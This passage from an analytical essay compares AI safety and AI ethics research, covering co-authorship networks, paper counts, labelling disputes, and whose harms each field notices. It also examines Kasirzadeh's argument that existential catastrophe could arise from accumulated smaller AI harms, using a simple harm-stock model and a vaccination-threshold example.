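They also found that the most connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two camps, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Stronger evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were linked by five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

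Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a model to give every paper a score from 1 to 4 for how directly it engaged with the other field, and another for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A paper with low scores on both counted as disengaged even if it cited the other field in passing. Mentions were more common than engagement, with a quarter of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers referring to the other field at least once. The researchers checked the model's scores on 272 papers. Their own scores agreed only modestly with the model's at first. Agreement became substantial only after they read its explanations and revised some of their scores, so the check was not fully independent.

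A figure of 95.4 per cent may also be fairly normal. There is little reason for a paper on the internal circuits of a language model to discuss hiring, and the study does not compare the two fields with other neighbouring ones. The more useful finding is that the two fields work on many of the same problems, including systems that nobody can explain, benchmarks that do not measure what they are supposed to, poor information about training data, and weak governance. On governance, ethics papers mostly cover who should be accountable for harm, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems robust and reliable.

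Working separately on shared problems has drawbacks. For example, filters that remove toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that these filters and alignment training, both meant to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers framed these findings as ethics, although a safety engineer would be best placed to fix the filter.

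### Growth without proof of displacement

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety passed ethics for the first time. But ethics research also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, while the conferences expanded from 6,946 papers to 20,160. Ethics grew faster than the conferences did, since it would have had only about 920 papers in 2025 if it had kept its 2020 share.

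These figures rule out a collapse of ethics research at the ten conferences, but safety research may still have displaced some of it. Ethics might have reached 2,000 papers if safety had attracted fewer young researchers, or it might have stayed at 1,213 even if safety had attracted none. Paper counts alone cannot settle this. Better evidence would be how many individual researchers switched from ethics to safety, and whether universities that hired safety staff then hired fewer people in ethics.

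The definitions matter too. Silva and Oduro put robustness and most explainability research in a separate category, while Roytburg and Miller counted much of it as safety. On papers that appeared in both samples, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 per cent of their safety labels. Silva and Oduro's sample also left out journals and workshops, as well as preprints and industry reports, where safety researchers often publish.

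Most safety research is not about extinction. Work on interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample, while control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. If safety is taking resources from ethics, most of those resources go to research on how models work and how to make them behave as intended. Some of that research could also help reduce bias.

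Silva and Oduro make a stronger case about whose harm safety researchers notice. None of the 2,182 safety papers they examined named Black communities in its abstract. They also report that only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. This comparison is less fair, because their rules did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. An abstract about preventing a pandemic could therefore have been counted as not mentioning harm.

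### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, accepts that AI might destroy humanity's prospects but argues that this could happen gradually, as smaller risks, usually called ethical or social, accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. The usual view, which the philosopher Toby Ord states explicitly, is that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Bostrom's definition leaves room for a gradual path because it does not require extinction. One participant in a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), similarly called it a misconception that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms.

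If the argument is right, a fairness team is already working on existential risk. That would require a chain of causes roughly like this:

1. AI systems cause many separate harms, such as biased decisions and false information.
2. These harms build up faster than courts, companies and journalists can repair them.
3. The build-up weakens something a society needs in a crisis, such as trust in doctors and officials.
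4. Past some threshold, the society breaks down, either by itself or when a shock arrives.
5. The damage is permanent.

The evidence for the first link is strong, because *Gender Shades* and the study of the American health algorithm each measured harm in a product in use. The second link has mixed support. Closer policing of one group can distort the arrest data that courts later use, so one biased decision can lead to another. But Microsoft and Face++ closed most of the accuracy gap in their face classifiers within months of the *Gender Shades* audit, which shows that some harms shrink once exposed.

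A simple model shows why the rate of repair matters so much. Let S be the stock of unrepaired harm, h the harm that AI adds each year, and r the share of the stock that society repairs each year. Then

S<sub>next year</sub> = (1 − r) × S<sub>this year</sub> + h

and the stock eventually levels off at h/r. With 10 units of new harm a year and a repair rate of 20 per cent, it levels off at 50. A society that breaks down at 100 would be safe. If the repair rate were 8 per cent, the stock would head for 125 and pass 100 in the twentieth year. Fairness work that prevented a quarter of the new harm would then avert the breakdown, because the stock would stay below 94, whereas preventing a tenth would only delay it by seven years.

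These numbers are all invented. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the harm from wrongful arrests and fake videos, so nobody can say which case is closer to reality. Fairness work also addresses only some of the harms Kasirzadeh has in mind. It might reduce wrongful arrests but would do little about fake videos, which can damage public trust without treating any group unequally.

The third and fourth links are easier to believe if small harms make a society less able to handle a sudden disaster. In an outbreak where each patient would infect three others, vaccination stops the spread once two-thirds of people are immune, assuming the vaccine fully protects them and everyone mixes equally. If 70 per cent of people accept vaccination, the outbreak shrinks. If acceptance then falls to 50 per cent in a group that makes up a fifth of the population, the overall rate drops to 66 per cent and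 the outbreak slowly grows. Biased hospital software could contribute to such a fall, since Obermeyer and colleagues suspected that distrust partly explained why Black patients received less care. However, they did not measure whether the software made anyone more distrustful or less willing to be vaccinated.

Permanence, the last link, has the least support. Societies have recovered from wars and plagues, and nobody has shown that damage from AI would be harder to reverse, although a government that used AI surveillance to crush all opposition might do nearly permanent damage. If the damage is not permanent, accumulated harm could still cause a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

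Silva and Oduro reach a similar conclusion by arguing that anti-Black racism has already been catastrophic for the people who suffered it, through slavery and colonialism, and that AI safety researchers fail to see this because of whose deaths they count. Slavery was certainly a catastrophe by any reasonable definition. That does not establish how much today's AI adds to the harm, but it does reveal a gap in how the law defines catastrophic risk. SB 53 covers only single incidents with one of its listed causes, so it would miss a biased care score that contributed to 1,000 deaths over a year, a few in each hospital. A legislature could add a threshold for total deaths, but it would then need to find out how many were due to the software. Auditors who compare outcomes between groups could help with that.
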